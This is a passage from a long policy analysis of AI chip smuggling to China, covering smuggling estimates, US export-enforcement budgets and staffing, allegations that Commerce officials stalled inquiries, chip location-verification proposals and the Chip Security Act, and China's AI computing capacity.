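| Total | about 2.8 million |

Most of the difference comes from the last source, the chips abroad. Without them, smuggled chips make up a quarter of ChinaTalk's total, or a third using Epoch AI's smuggling figure. The two groups therefore largely agree on the size of China's legal and domestic supply, although both drew on Epoch AI's data for it.

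A second ChinaTalk analyst instead estimated the total from the computing power Chinese companies need to train and run their models. The two analysts did not compare results until both had finished, and both arrived at about 2.8 million. Their agreement supports the total but is weak evidence about smuggling, because an overestimate of smuggled chips could cancel out an underestimate of remote access.

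CNAS's median estimates of the smuggled share are lower still, at 10 percent of the computing power for training that China acquired in 2024 and 6 percent of the power for running finished models. They cover only that year, before smugglers had B200s in quantity. CNAS also counted a large number of Huawei chips containing TSMC dies in China's total, which makes the smuggled share smaller.

Whether this much smuggling counts as "limited" depends on what the controls are for. If the aim is to keep China's total AI computing power far below America's, smuggling has not prevented that. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts 72 percent of the AI computing power produced since 2022 in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes itself. But if the aim is to deny China any militarily useful number of advanced chips, even the lowest estimate of how many were smuggled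 is far too high.

### What is known about 2026

None of the three estimates extends past December 2025, and the evidence since then is mixed. Epoch AI expected that the disruption of several large smuggling operations might reduce the flow, and the steep rise in Chinese black-market prices suggests that it did, at least for the newest servers. Lawful sales were too small to have replaced many of the smuggled chips. Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 H200s had reached mainland China under the new licences by November 2026. Together, those chips have a twelfth of the computing power that Epoch AI thinks smugglers delivered in 2025.

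The two Malaysian seizures are not enough to establish whether smugglers were still using Malaysia on the scale of the 2024 and 2025 trade gap. Together they were worth about $25 million, less than the gap's weekly average. That would be under 2 percent of a year's traffic if smuggling had continued on that scale, but it could be a large part of the remaining traffic if smuggling had already collapsed.

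Even if smuggling fell sharply, the chips already smuggled would remain. If smugglers moved half as much computing power in 2026 as Epoch AI estimates they moved in 2025, the total would be about 900,000 H100-equivalents, minus any chips that have broken down.

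## What enforcement costs and what the enforcing agency can do

In fiscal year 2024, BIS had $191 million to run all US export controls on goods with both civilian and military uses, including drone parts bound for Iran and machine tools bound for Russia. Chip smugglers alone probably made more than that. CNAS's median estimate is that about 94,000 H100s were smuggled in 2024. If smugglers bought them at $25,000 each and sold them at $50,000, they and their middlemen made about $2.3 billion before expenses. At a markup of only 28 percent, the lower of the two markups known from reported deals, they would still have made about $660 million.

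Gregory Allen's *Mismatch of Strategy and Budgets in AI Chip Export Controls*, published by CSIS shortly before the 2024 election, similarly compared BIS's staff of fewer than 600 with at least eight smuggling networks, each of which had done deals worth more than $100 million, according to The Information.

An enforcement agency doesn't have to outspend the smugglers it pursues. Seizing a $50 million shipment costs the smuggler $50 million and may take an agent a few months. The size of the smugglers' profits matters more, because larger profits let them spend more on front companies, forged papers and bribes.

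### What Congress has paid for

| Fiscal year (from 1 October of the year before) | BIS funding | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $191 million | Enacted |
| 2026 | $235 million | Enacted |
| 2027 | $450 million | Requested by the administration |
| 2027 | $414.2 million | Senate committee draft |

BIS wants to spend most of its requested 2027 budget increase on enforcement. It asked for $301 million for enforcement, up from $122 million, and for 370 more posts. In *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)*, trade lawyer Torres (2026) gives a lower figure of about $255 million for export enforcement operations, which would still be more than double the current amount. Torres writes that BIS plans to hire nearly 290 more agents and station 40 more export control officers abroad. It had about 11 such officers in 2024.

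Congress seems willing to pay, but it is slow. President Trump signed the 2026 funding act on 23 January 2026 (House Appropriations Committee, *Advancing American Strength*, 2026), almost four months into the fiscal year it covered. The 2027 fiscal year began under a stopgap law that runs to 11 December 2026 (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to the Senate Amendment to H.R. 1520*, 2026). Stopgap laws normally hold an agency to the previous year's rate of spending, so BIS cannot hire hundreds of agents on the basis of its budget request alone.

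The Senate figure, only 8 percent below the request, comes from the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice, Science, and Related Agencies* (2026), a draft of 12 November. BIS could keep $94 million of it until it is spent, which would help with multiyear purchases such as software. But even if the draft became law soon, new agents would need time to train and build cases. Chip prosecutions have typically come two years or more after the smuggling began, so the extra money might produce few indictments before 2029.

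### 150 agents and 40 analysts

In December 2024, Matthew Axelrod, who then led export enforcement at BIS, said the agency had about 150 agents and 40 analysts, while American companies had made more than 32 million exports of dual-use items in 2021 (Axelrod 2024, *Assistant Secretary for Export Enforcement Matthew S. Axelrod Delivers Remarks*). That is about 170,000 exports for each agent or analyst.

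The problem is less hopeless for AI chips than the ratio makes it look. Most of the 32 million exports were harmless, and two large buyers, Megaspeed and Super Micro's customer in Southeast Asia, account for most of the computing power in the reported smuggling cases. A small team assigned only to track the region's largest buyers could have looked at both.

But BIS would have to take that team from other urgent work. Axelrod said that more than 85 percent of its cases already involved a priority technology, user or use, up from 70 percent a year earlier. Those priorities include Russian weapons and Iranian drones, so without new staff, BIS might have to drop an investigation into missile parts to take on another chip case.

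Officers abroad are even scarcer. An officer who made three inspections a week would make about 150 a year, so 11 officers could make about 1,650 across all goods and countries. Another 40 officers would raise that to about 7,650. Officers also need the host government's permission to inspect.

BIS's data tools have improved more than its staffing. Until October 2024, officials checked the foreign parties in licence applications against intelligence files by hand and could cover about 800 of the roughly 40,000 applications a year. The Commerce Screening System, which BIS built with the National Security Agency, can check all of them. In its first two months, it screened more than 7,300 applications and flagged over 420, or about 6 percent, for a closer look. At that rate, licensing officers would have about 2,300 extra reviews a year.

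The system screens licence applications, which chip smugglers mostly avoided filing. Now that a front company in Malaysia or Thailand needs a licence, the system can check its name before the chips leave. This may be the most useful effect of the new licence requirement, but it only works if the intelligence files contain something about the company, so a newly founded front will probably pass.

Banks also supply data. BIS and the Treasury gave them key terms to use when they report payments that suggest export evasion. By late 2024 analysts had reviewed more than 1,400 such reports and acted on over 160, about one in nine. Because shipping companies pay for servers in this trade, the reports are a cheap source of leads, but somebody still has to follow them up.

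### Can fines cover the bill?

More enforcement pays for itself in cash terms if the additional penalties it brings in exceed its cost. The proposed increase in enforcement spending is $179 million a year. The Commerce Department said that penalties had risen from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025, according to Caputo and Curi (2026) in *Top Republican alleges larger Nvidia China scandal*. The 2025 total would have covered the entire BIS budget for either 2024 or 2026.

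But penalties were unusually low in 2024. In 2023 BIS imposed a single $300 million penalty on Seagate, which had shipped millions of hard drives to Huawei, so penalties rose by at most 8 percent from 2023 to 2025. An agency funded by fines would have had ample money in 2023, almost none in 2024 and plenty again in 2025.

These sums are also the penalties imposed, and the government may collect them late or never. BIS let Seagate pay its penalty over five years. The money goes to the Treasury by default, and BIS can spend it only if Congress authorizes it.

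A worse problem with relying on fines is that better enforcement can reduce the agency's revenue. That revenue equals the number of violations, times the share that investigators catch, times the average sum they collect. Suppose companies commit 100 violations a year, investigators catch 10 percent, and each case brings in $2 million, for a total of $20 million. If BIS doubles the share it catches to 20 percent and violations fall to 40 as a result, the total drops to $16 million.

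Relying on fines for revenue would also lead BIS to pursue the wrong targets. Seagate could pay because it is a large company with a lot to lose. An agency that needed revenue would pursue companies like Seagate and leave alone the shell companies that smuggle chips.

A better way to judge the spending is by its cost per chip kept out of China. If the extra $179 million stopped a tenth of the 480,000 H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's middle estimate for 2025, the cost would be about $3,700 each, or 15 percent of the price of an H100. If it stopped only a hundredth, the cost would be about $37,000 each, more than the price of an H100. Nobody has shown which fraction is more realistic, and the result depends partly on whether officials let the new agents pursue the cases they find.

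### The charge that officials blocked inquiries

In December 2026, CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* reported that dozens of inquiries into alleged transfers of Nvidia chips to China "ground virtually to a halt" in 2025. One former official said, "Cases died inside Commerce." The report said investigators became so frustrated with interference from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and others that they began sending cases to the FBI. This account relies on the passages quoted in Political Wire's *Lutnick and Aides Impeded Probes Into Chip Smuggling* (2026).

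International Business Times' *Commerce Investigators Sent Nvidia Cases to FBI After Being Thwarted Within Department* (2026) notes that CBS relied on four anonymous sources and that a spokesman for Lutnick called the allegations "completely false". Former officials made a similar complaint about failures to act on evidence in an earlier CBS News report, *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling*. Disgruntled former employees may exaggerate, but Caputo and Curi report that some of Lutnick's colleagues, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and other administration officials, have also accused the department of slow-walking efforts to keep Nvidia chips from China's military.

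Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, accuses Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, of having "outsourced" oversight to Nvidia. The Commerce Department replied by citing its rise in penalties. That is a poor answer to the charge, because penalties can come from old cases about other goods. The total could rise twentyfold in a year when every chip inquiry made no progress.

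One of the inquiries concerned Megaspeed. Commerce began examining the company in 2024 after its own monitoring raised concerns, according to a joint statement with the Justice Department cited in EconoTimes' *U.S. Justice Department Leads Criminal Probe Into Megaspeed Chip Sales* (2026). BIS therefore noticed Megaspeed while Nvidia was still selling to it. In 2025 Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, emailed the investigators to ask about the inquiry and said Kessler had given permission. The email alarmed the agents, and the case soon moved to the Justice Department, according to the New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *Commerce Dept. Chip Inquiry Was Halted After Nvidia Intervention* (2026).

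The transfer can be interpreted in two ways. People familiar with it told the Times that officials wanted to protect the case from any taint. A serious inquiry might well have gone to criminal prosecutors anyway, and they are still pursuing it. Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026), a timeline compiled from press reports, also cites an unnamed official who said Kessler told staff to handle the matter "strictly by the book" within hours of seeing the emails. On the other hand, Singapore asked Washington for help in September 2025 and, according to the same timeline, received "limited information or assistance", although sharing files with a friendly government takes very little effort.

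If CBS's sources are right that dozens of other inquiries stalled, a shortage of money does not explain it, because BIS's budget was about the same in 2025 as in 2024. This would support Sanders's view that political will is lacking. The administration has since asked Congress to nearly double BIS's budget. That request is easier to explain if its leaders favour enforcement in general but hesitate when a case involves Nvidia than if they simply want to protect smugglers.

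Funding and the will to enforce the controls also make each other more effective. If superiors block half the chip cases, doubling the number of agents only restores what the original agents could have done without interference. While the allegations of interference remain unresolved, the FBI is a useful second way to pursue cases, though it lacks BIS's licensing records and specialists.

### Cheaper ways to find smugglers

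Giving the government more time to bring export cases would cost it almost nothing. David Peters, who now leads export enforcement at BIS, asked Congress in February 2026 to extend the limit from five years after a violation to ten, according to Torres. Congress made the same change for most sanctions in 2024. American intelligence first heard of the Toshiba sales five years after the first deal, so a five-year limit can be too short. A longer limit would worry a server maker that expects to be in business in 2035, but not a broker who plans to dissolve the company next year. It also would not recover any chips.

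Rewards for informants could bring cases to light sooner, because large-scale smuggling involves many people who could report it. In the Super Micro case, for example, workers would have been needed to set out the thousands of replica servers that prosecutors describe. The Senate Appropriations Committee's draft would let BIS pay informants from its budget but doesn't set a rate. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner introduced in 2025, would give them 10 to 30 percent of the fines the government collects.

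A reward of 30 percent of the fine could be worth millions to an employee of a large American manufacturer. A clerk at a shell company in Kuala Lumpur may know which ship the servers are on, but would get nothing because BIS could not collect the fine. A fixed payment for information that leads to a seizure would work better in such cases. If BIS paid $1 million for a tip that stopped a $50 million shipment, the reward would be 2 percent of the value of the goods. BIS would have to pay when the chips are seized rather than at the end of a trial, and it would get many worthless tips from people hoping for the money.

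Jensen Huang told Congress that "the supply chain is very complicated", International Business Times reports. If companies had to notify BIS of every resale, the government could see more of that chain than any single seller can. Congress imposed a similar requirement on supercomputer exporters in the 1990s. Under such a rule, BIS could have seen one customer's purchases jump to seven times their average in spring 2025, or another customer keep buying after Nvidia had cut it off.

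Smugglers could lie in their notices, but a lie on a government form is often easier to prove than a wilful export violation. Resellers abroad that file nothing are a bigger problem. American sellers could refuse to supply anyone who doesn't agree by contract to report, but this works only as far down the supply chain as somebody checks compliance. If BIS received 20,000 notices a year, each of its 40 analysts would also have to read 500 on top of their existing work.

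### What compliance costs sellers and lawful buyers

BIS can get sellers to investigate at their own expense by making them responsible for what happens to their products. It has taken a step in this direction by treating a company's decision not to disclose a significant violation as a reason for a heavier penalty. Axelrod credited that policy and BIS's higher profile with an increase of nearly 70 percent in significant disclosures over 18 months. However, the companies that report their own violations are seldom the ones running smuggling rings.

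Direct costs look small for the industry as a whole. Suppose sellers together hired 500 investigators, more than three times the number of agents BIS had in 2024. At $200,000 each, they would cost $100 million a year. Spread over a million chips, that is $100 a chip, or 0.4 percent of the price of an H100.

Lawful buyers could lose far more through mistakes and delays. If 20 of every 1,000 orders come from smugglers, a seller that catches 90 percent of those and wrongly flags 5 percent of the honest orders will turn away 18 smugglers' orders and 49 honest ones. Heavier penalties push sellers to flag more orders. An honest start-up in Jakarta with no track record looks much like a front company, and a private seller does not have to explain a refusal.

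Waiting for a licence costs money too. If servers last four years, a Malaysian company that orders 100 B300 servers for $55 million and waits two months loses about $2.3 million of their useful life. The same delay on $10 billion of lawful sales would cost buyers about $420 million, nearly as much as BIS requested for all of 2027. Sales of that size are plausible in the region, since Megaspeed alone had contracts worth more than $13 billion, according to Reuters figures in International Business Times. Hiring licensing officers to shorten the wait would therefore save buyers much more than it would cost taxpayers.

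Compliance also costs small sellers more per server. A distributor that sells 50 servers a year and hires one compliance officer for $200,000 adds $4,000 to the cost of each, while a company that sells 5,000 adds $40. Small distributors would lose business to large ones or leave the trade. This would hurt the honest ones, but BIS would have fewer sellers to watch, and those that remained would have assets to pay fines.

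## Tests of technology that reports where a chip is

If BIS could verify an AI chip's location remotely, it would not have to send one of its few officers abroad to find out whether a server had left Malaysia. Sanders's forecast that smuggling could become negligible rests mainly on this idea. Researchers have analysed it far more than they have tested it.

### How a reply limits the distance

Nvidia's recent data-centre chips each hold a secret cryptographic key. In the delay method, a "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its key and returns it, and the server times the exchange. The signature identifies the chip, and using a new random number each time prevents anyone from reusing a recorded answer. The time sets a maximum distance between the chip and the server, because no signal can travel faster than light.

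Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the signal spent at most 5 going each way, so the chip is at most about 1,000 kilometres from the server:

maximum distance in km = 200 × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2.

Radio signals travel faster through air than light does through fibre, so the strict physical limit is about 1,500 kilometres. The chip is usually much closer than either distance, because signing takes time and cables rarely run straight.

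A quick reply rules out distant places, but a congested network can delay the reply from a nearby chip, so a slow reply does not rule out any location. Hainan, the nearest large part of China to Singapore, is almost 2,000 kilometres away, so a chip that answers a Singapore server within 13 milliseconds cannot be in China, even by the strict limit. The method suits Malaysia much better than northern Vietnam, because Hanoi is less than 150 kilometres from the Chinese border and a chip there would have to answer a local server within about a millisecond to show that it is not in China.

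Satellite positioning would be simpler, but its signals are too weak to get through data-centre walls and are easy to fake, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

### Software on existing chips

Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, review ten kinds of check that could start within about a year. They rate delay checks "high" for effectiveness, but say that their ratings are judgements and that they ran no tests. The evidence that the method works on real hardware is a prototype on Nvidia's H100. They call it rudimentary and report no error rates for it. They add that Nvidia is developing its own version, reportedly for its Blackwell chips first.

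The method looks cheap. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the firmware would cost under $1 million and that 100 to 500 landmark servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Spread over a million chips, the upper figure is $12.50 per chip a year. An earlier study by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, also favoured a software-only scheme. Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that study's estimate as less than $1 million over several years, with several dozen servers.

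*Tracking AI Chips*, by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, is the most careful assessment of whether the money would be well spent. CSET required a method to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable, and found that only delay checks and physical inspections qualified. It then simulated more than 10 million scenarios with different assumptions. Inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than delay checks, co-author Jacob Feldgoise told Tavenner in *Should We Track AI Chips?*. The result on relative cost is robust, but a simulation cannot show how many smugglers would evade the system. Feldgoise called the amount of deterrence "unknowable" and said that preventing smuggling completely would be impossible.

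Delay checks also cannot find a chip until somebody installs it and connects it to a network. Smugglers usually take possession of a server while it is in a crate or a warehouse, where it sends no signal.

### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia already sells chips with software that could do part of this job. It announced the software in December 2025 as an optional service for monitoring the temperature, power use and performance of a customer's chips. A small program that the customer installs on its servers sends data to an Nvidia portal. According to Nvidia, the general release can display a customer's chips worldwide or by site and check their integrity. Nvidia told Wccftech that the software can indicate which country a chip is running in. The company would not say whether the software could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which relays a report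 by MIT Technology Review.

On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips to use Fleet Intelligence, which had been voluntary for everyone (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). Megaspeed is roughly this kind of company, so the requirement covers an important group of buyers. But the requirement is Nvidia's own policy, which the company can relax, and it does not reach a reseller that never switches the servers on.

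The program's more basic weakness, according to Rajaraman and colleagues, is that it runs on the customer's machines, so the customer can disable or remove it. Fleet Intelligence can help an honest cloud company notice that its chips have gone missing, but a dishonest one can stop reporting. Nvidia would then have to cut off supplies, which would hurt only a customer that wants to buy more.

### A radio inside the chip

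Rajaraman and colleagues propose a scheme, 5G CATS, that checks a chip's location without going through the owner's software. It puts a 5G radio, a cryptographic unit and a lock into the same package as the processor. A licensed telephone company would run a private 5G cell at each approved data centre. The chip would answer timed challenges over that cell and would stop computing if it failed them.

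Nobody has built the chip. The researchers simulated the radio link in 20 versions of a cell, with 1,000 checks in each, to see how much the timing of honest replies varies. A verifier has to accept nearly all honest replies, including slow ones, so someone relaying messages for a chip in a forbidden place can hide the extra travel time in the gap between the fastest honest reply and the slowest acceptable one. Signals travel 200 kilometres per millisecond and have to go both ways, so each millisecond of this gap hides about 100 kilometres.

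| Simulated result | Ordinary 5G | 5G CATS |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between the fastest honest reply and the cut-off | 39.28 ms | 2.60 ms |
| Estimated distance that the gap can hide | 3,928 km | 260 km |
| Distance from which the verifier rejected every forwarded reply | 2,000 km | 300 km |

A 260-kilometre gap would be good enough for Malaysia but not for Hanoi. The simulated cell also served only one chip, with a clear line of sight and no other traffic, whereas a real cell might have to serve thousands. The researchers therefore do not claim that a real network would perform the same.

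The researchers also found that automatic locks could permanently disable honest chips. They set the cut-off so that one honest reply in 1,000 would fail. If a single failure disabled a chip for good, an honest chip would have a 63 percent chance of locking itself within 1,000 checks. When they applied that rule to their simulated replies, it disabled 11 of 20 honest chips. They propose short permits instead, so that a chip that fails a check stops only until it passes the next one. On the simulated replies, this rule never halted an honest chip for more than one round at a time. They also specified, but did not simulate, a safeguard that compares the chip's reported location with the telephone company's records of which cell it is using.

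New hardware would also take years to arrive. Ansari cites estimates that on-chip features, such as meters that measure how much computing a chip does, would take 18 months to 4 years to develop, and that it would take another 4 years before enough of the new chips were in use. If a chip with a built-in radio took as long, today's chips would be near the end of their useful lives before it became common.

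### Inspections and hidden trackers

Inspectors can examine chips that no software reports on, but inspections are expensive and people can deceive the inspectors. According to Avellar and Grunewald, one of the Super Micro defendants posed as an assistant from the site's local law firm during an inspection where replicas had been substituted for servers. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors check the identity of everyone present. A chip's signed response to a challenge, produced in front of the inspector, is much harder to fake than a serial number on a sticker.

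Avellar and Grunewald also suggest choosing chips at random and giving the owner 24 to 48 hours to send them to a nearby American embassy. If a company has moved a tenth of its chips to China, 29 random requests have a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them. If it has moved only one percent, BIS would need about 300 requests for the same chance. CSET rejects mail-in checks as insufficiently secure. Avellar and Grunewald rate them "high" but acknowledge that owners could swap serial numbers or send replicas. Embassies would need trained staff and secure storage, and nobody seems to have tried the idea on AI chips.

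Trackers in shipments work during transit, when delay checks cannot. Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) quotes a Reuters report that American authorities have secretly put trackers in selected shipments they considered likely to go to China. A tracker follows the box or server it is hidden in, so it is useful for investigating a known suspect, but it does not show where the chips are a year after delivery.

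| Method | State of development | When it can locate a chip |
|---|---|---|
| Delay checks by software | Rudimentary H100 prototype; Nvidia is developing a version | Whenever the chip is running and the owner allows replies |
| Radio and lock inside the chip | Simulation only | Whenever the chip is running at an approved site |
| Physical inspection | In use | On the day of the visit |
| Tracker in a shipment | In use for selected shipments | Until somebody finds it or unpacks the goods |

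### What the Chip Security Act would require

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to make such checks compulsory. The original text, published by the House Select Committee on China, gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on the chip product itself before export. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, it would also have required exporters to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering.

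By July 2025, the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) allowed on-site audits or certification by an American company instead of a check by the chip. In March 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously passed a version that increased the time Commerce had to a year. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the bill requires only "periodic" audits, since an owner who knows the date can prepare.

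Representative Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), offered in June, keeps the one-year deadline but leaves most decisions to Commerce. It applies to data-centre chips that go to or move within foreign countries. Commerce would first study the options, and its requirements would have to follow its own recommendations. Commerce could meet the amendment's terms with audits alone. It could also keep a record of each chip's location and user, and require companies to report chips whose location they could not confirm, but it would not have to do either. The text does not direct Commerce to require hardware changes or a "kill switch" that disables chips remotely, so the law would not by itself bring about anything like 5G CATS. Commerce could waive the rules if they burdened American competitiveness too heavily and certain other conditions held.

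The House's annual defence bill now includes the Chip Security Act, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026), so Congress may soon settle the matter.

### Objections from industry and other critics

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia has not confirmed this. Both statements could be true, because a company may be able to build a system that nobody has tried at scale.

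Chips already sold are a harder problem. Supporters say these chips need only a software update, because the keys are already in the hardware, and Transformer cites an estimate that this could take as little as six months. An honest data centre operator in Malaysia could then start reporting where its H100s are, but the owner of a smuggled H100 in Shenzhen would not install the update. The locations of the hundreds of thousands of chips that smugglers have probably already delivered would therefore remain unreported.

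An owner who refuses to cooperate cannot forge the chip's signature without its key, but can keep the chip from answering. Avellar and Grunewald also warn that attackers could manipulate network delays or take over a landmark server. More servers near high-risk borders and a central register of chips would make this harder, though not impossible.

The Center for AI Safety, which supports the bill, responds to privacy concerns by arguing that the software would confirm only a chip's approximate region and could not detect what the chip was computing. This is a good answer for the delay check itself, but it is less convincing for the June text, which would let Commerce record the location and current user of every exported chip.

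Foreign customers may also distrust a chip that responds to a server run for the US government. Transformer reports that Chinese authorities questioned the security of Nvidia's chips after the bill appeared, and that Nvidia denied they contained backdoors or kill switches. Distrust could help Huawei, though its chips lag well behind Nvidia's. But the June text calls for Commerce to consider looser export rules for countries where chips carry such checks. A Malaysian company that now waits for a licence might gladly accept a location check if it got its servers two months sooner.

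New software can introduce security flaws, and a server that contacts thousands of data centres is an attractive target. Supporters want to limit the software to exchanging signed messages. Under the June text, Commerce must prioritise cybersecurity when it considers stronger requirements, but only outside testing would show whether a particular design was safe.

Even a perfect location check would not show who was using a chip remotely. Tech Policy Press gives the example of a chip in Singapore that could be serving either an American company or an intermediary with ties to China, and the reply time would be the same in both cases.

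### What a missing reply would prove

A chip may fail to answer because it is in China, broken, in storage or cut off from the network. Suppose that a million chips abroad should report every month, that smugglers have taken 1 percent of them and those don't report, and that 3 percent of the rest miss a report for innocent reasons. About 40,000 chips would then be silent, and one in four of those would be smuggled. A missed report would therefore justify a phone call but fall far short of the evidence needed for a conviction. A late reply is even weaker evidence, since congestion alone can delay it.

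Many missing replies from one site are much stronger evidence. A study cited by Avellar and Grunewald found that a computing centre replaced about 0.45 percent of its A100s and H100s a year. At that rate, a data centre with 10,000 chips would lose about 45 a year, so breakdowns could not explain why 2,000 stopped replying at once. A power cut or a delayed installation could explain it, and an inspector could check by visiting.

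A licence could also require every chip to report its location within 30 days of delivery. BIS could then penalise a company for failing to comply without proving where the chips had gone. The deadline would have come too late to stop the $510 million in servers that allegedly went to China within a few weeks in 2025, but it would have given investigators a lead by June of that year, rather than whenever they first heard of Company-1.

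Sellers could limit the loss further by holding back later deliveries until the first chips reported their location. If a new customer could get only $10 million worth of chips before then, at $25,000 per H100-equivalent, smugglers would need about 1,200 front companies to obtain the 480,000 H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's middle estimate for 2025. Smuggling on that scale would be very difficult. But this figure holds only if sellers recognise a new front company as new, and if established customers with working data centres do not divert chips after the first report.

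## Effects of leaky controls on China's computing power, AI models and chipmaking

Even if sellers can trace new chips, Chinese companies already have a large stock of older ones. Leaky controls still constrain China if its companies have far less computing power than they would have bought in a free market. ChinaTalk estimates that China had 2.8 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. That was 14 percent of the roughly 20 million that the leading chip designers had sold worldwide. The table shows which chips make up each part of the estimate and how uncertain it is.

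| Source | Main components | H100-equivalents | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawful imports | 1.5 million H20s, worth 224,000; H800s, 116,000; A100s and A800s, about 100,000 | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | H100s, H200s and B200s | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Chinese-made chips | Huawei, about 700,000; Alibaba, about 70,000 | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
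| Chips abroad, used remotely | Data centres, mainly in Southeast Asia | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |

About 1.8 million of these H100-equivalents were in China. Google's self-designed chips alone amounted to almost 4 million, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* gives a narrower American lead, 14.3 million AI chips to 4.6 million, but it counts slow and fast chips equally.

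The lead in computing power is growing. Epoch AI (2026), in a study of Huawei's prospects, estimates that Huawei will make 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026, while Nvidia will make 23 million, which is more than the whole industry sold from 2022 to 2025. If smugglers delivered half as much as in 2025 and 40,000 H200s arrived under licence, China would end 2026 with about 3 million H100-equivalents in the country, not counting those added by its smaller chipmakers.

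These figures measure arithmetic speed, so they undervalue the H20. The chip is slow at arithmetic, but its memory is faster than the H100's, at 4 terabytes per second against 3.35. Memory speed matters most when a trained model generates an answer, because the chip spends much of that time reading the model from memory. Measured by memory speed, China's H20s equal about 1.8 million H100s, eight times their value in the table. China's shortage of chips is therefore much less severe for running models than for training them, and it bought most of its capacity for running them legally.

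An official Chinese figure roughly supports the estimate for chips inside the country. A reader of ChinaTalk's article pointed to a government speech that put China's AI computing power at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. If the figure refers to 16-bit speed, as such figures usually do, it equals the computing power of about 1.6 million H100s.

ChinaTalk's second estimate, which starts from what Chinese companies do with their chips, is less reliable than its agreement with the first suggests. It finds only about 560,000 H100-equivalents in use, and reaches 2.8 million by assuming that a fifth of China's chips are working at any moment. At 30 percent the total would be 1.9 million, and at 10 percent 5.6 million. The assumption is also hard to reconcile with Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit*, which concludes from a tour of Chinese AI companies that a shortage of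 computing power is holding them back. Companies that are short of chips don't normally leave four out of five idle. Many of the idle chips may be waiting for installation or belong to owners who have little use for them. CSIS argues that national totals matter less than whether one Chinese laboratory can gather enough chips to match the best American ones.

### Renting chips abroad

Remote access is the largest source in the table and the least certain. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, puts it between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. The lower figure comes from deals that companies or journalists have reported. For the upper figure, King started with the 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide and subtracted those sold to China, those whose owners don't rent them out and those that American AI laboratories use. Other customers also use the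 remaining 9 million, so Chinese companies cannot be renting all of them. King thinks the true figure is probably near the bottom of the range.

In December 2025 the Chinese internet company Tencent agreed to pay $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s at a Japanese cloud provider, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank. That is about 37,500 H100-equivalents, nearly as much computing power as all the H200s that Grunewald thinks had reached China under licence by November 2026.

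The Carnegie Endowment reports that Alibaba and ByteDance have been training their latest models in Southeast Asia. The chips in a training run exchange data mainly with one another inside the data centre. A developer in Beijing only has to send the training data once and collect the finished model, so a signal delay of a tenth of a second hardly matters. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use distant chips for large training runs, because signals take too long to travel, but Chinese rules on sending users' data abroad may be a bigger obstacle than distance.

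For Washington, one advantage of rented chips over smuggled ones is that someone can cut off the customer's access. The company renting them out usually wants to keep buying from Nvidia, and the chips stay in a country that may cooperate. These companies would bear part of the cost of a cut-off because, according to the Carnegie Endowment, Chinese customers have reserved much of Southeast Asia's new capacity on contracts of five to seven years.

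The Tencent deal has a combined TPP of 540 million, 45 times the limit above which BIS began to require licences in November 2026. A company could try to stay legal by renting from many unconnected data centres, each below the limit. With 760 H100s in each, it would take about 1,350 data centres to supply the million H100-equivalents in ChinaTalk's estimate, and none would be large enough to train a leading model.

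The November rule applies to exporters who ship chips to such data centres. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, would let BIS control the remote use itself. This would give the policy a firmer legal basis and extend it to chips in American data centres, which nobody exports. Cloud companies would then have to find out who their customers are. A front company that can fool a server maker can also fool a cloud company, but the cloud company sees the customer's account every day and can check again.

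### How far behind Chinese models are

DeepSeek V4 Pro, which a Chinese laboratory released in April 2026, was about eight months behind the best American models, according to CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. CAISI treats models as students and test tasks as exam questions. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the model's chance of solving the task is

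p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

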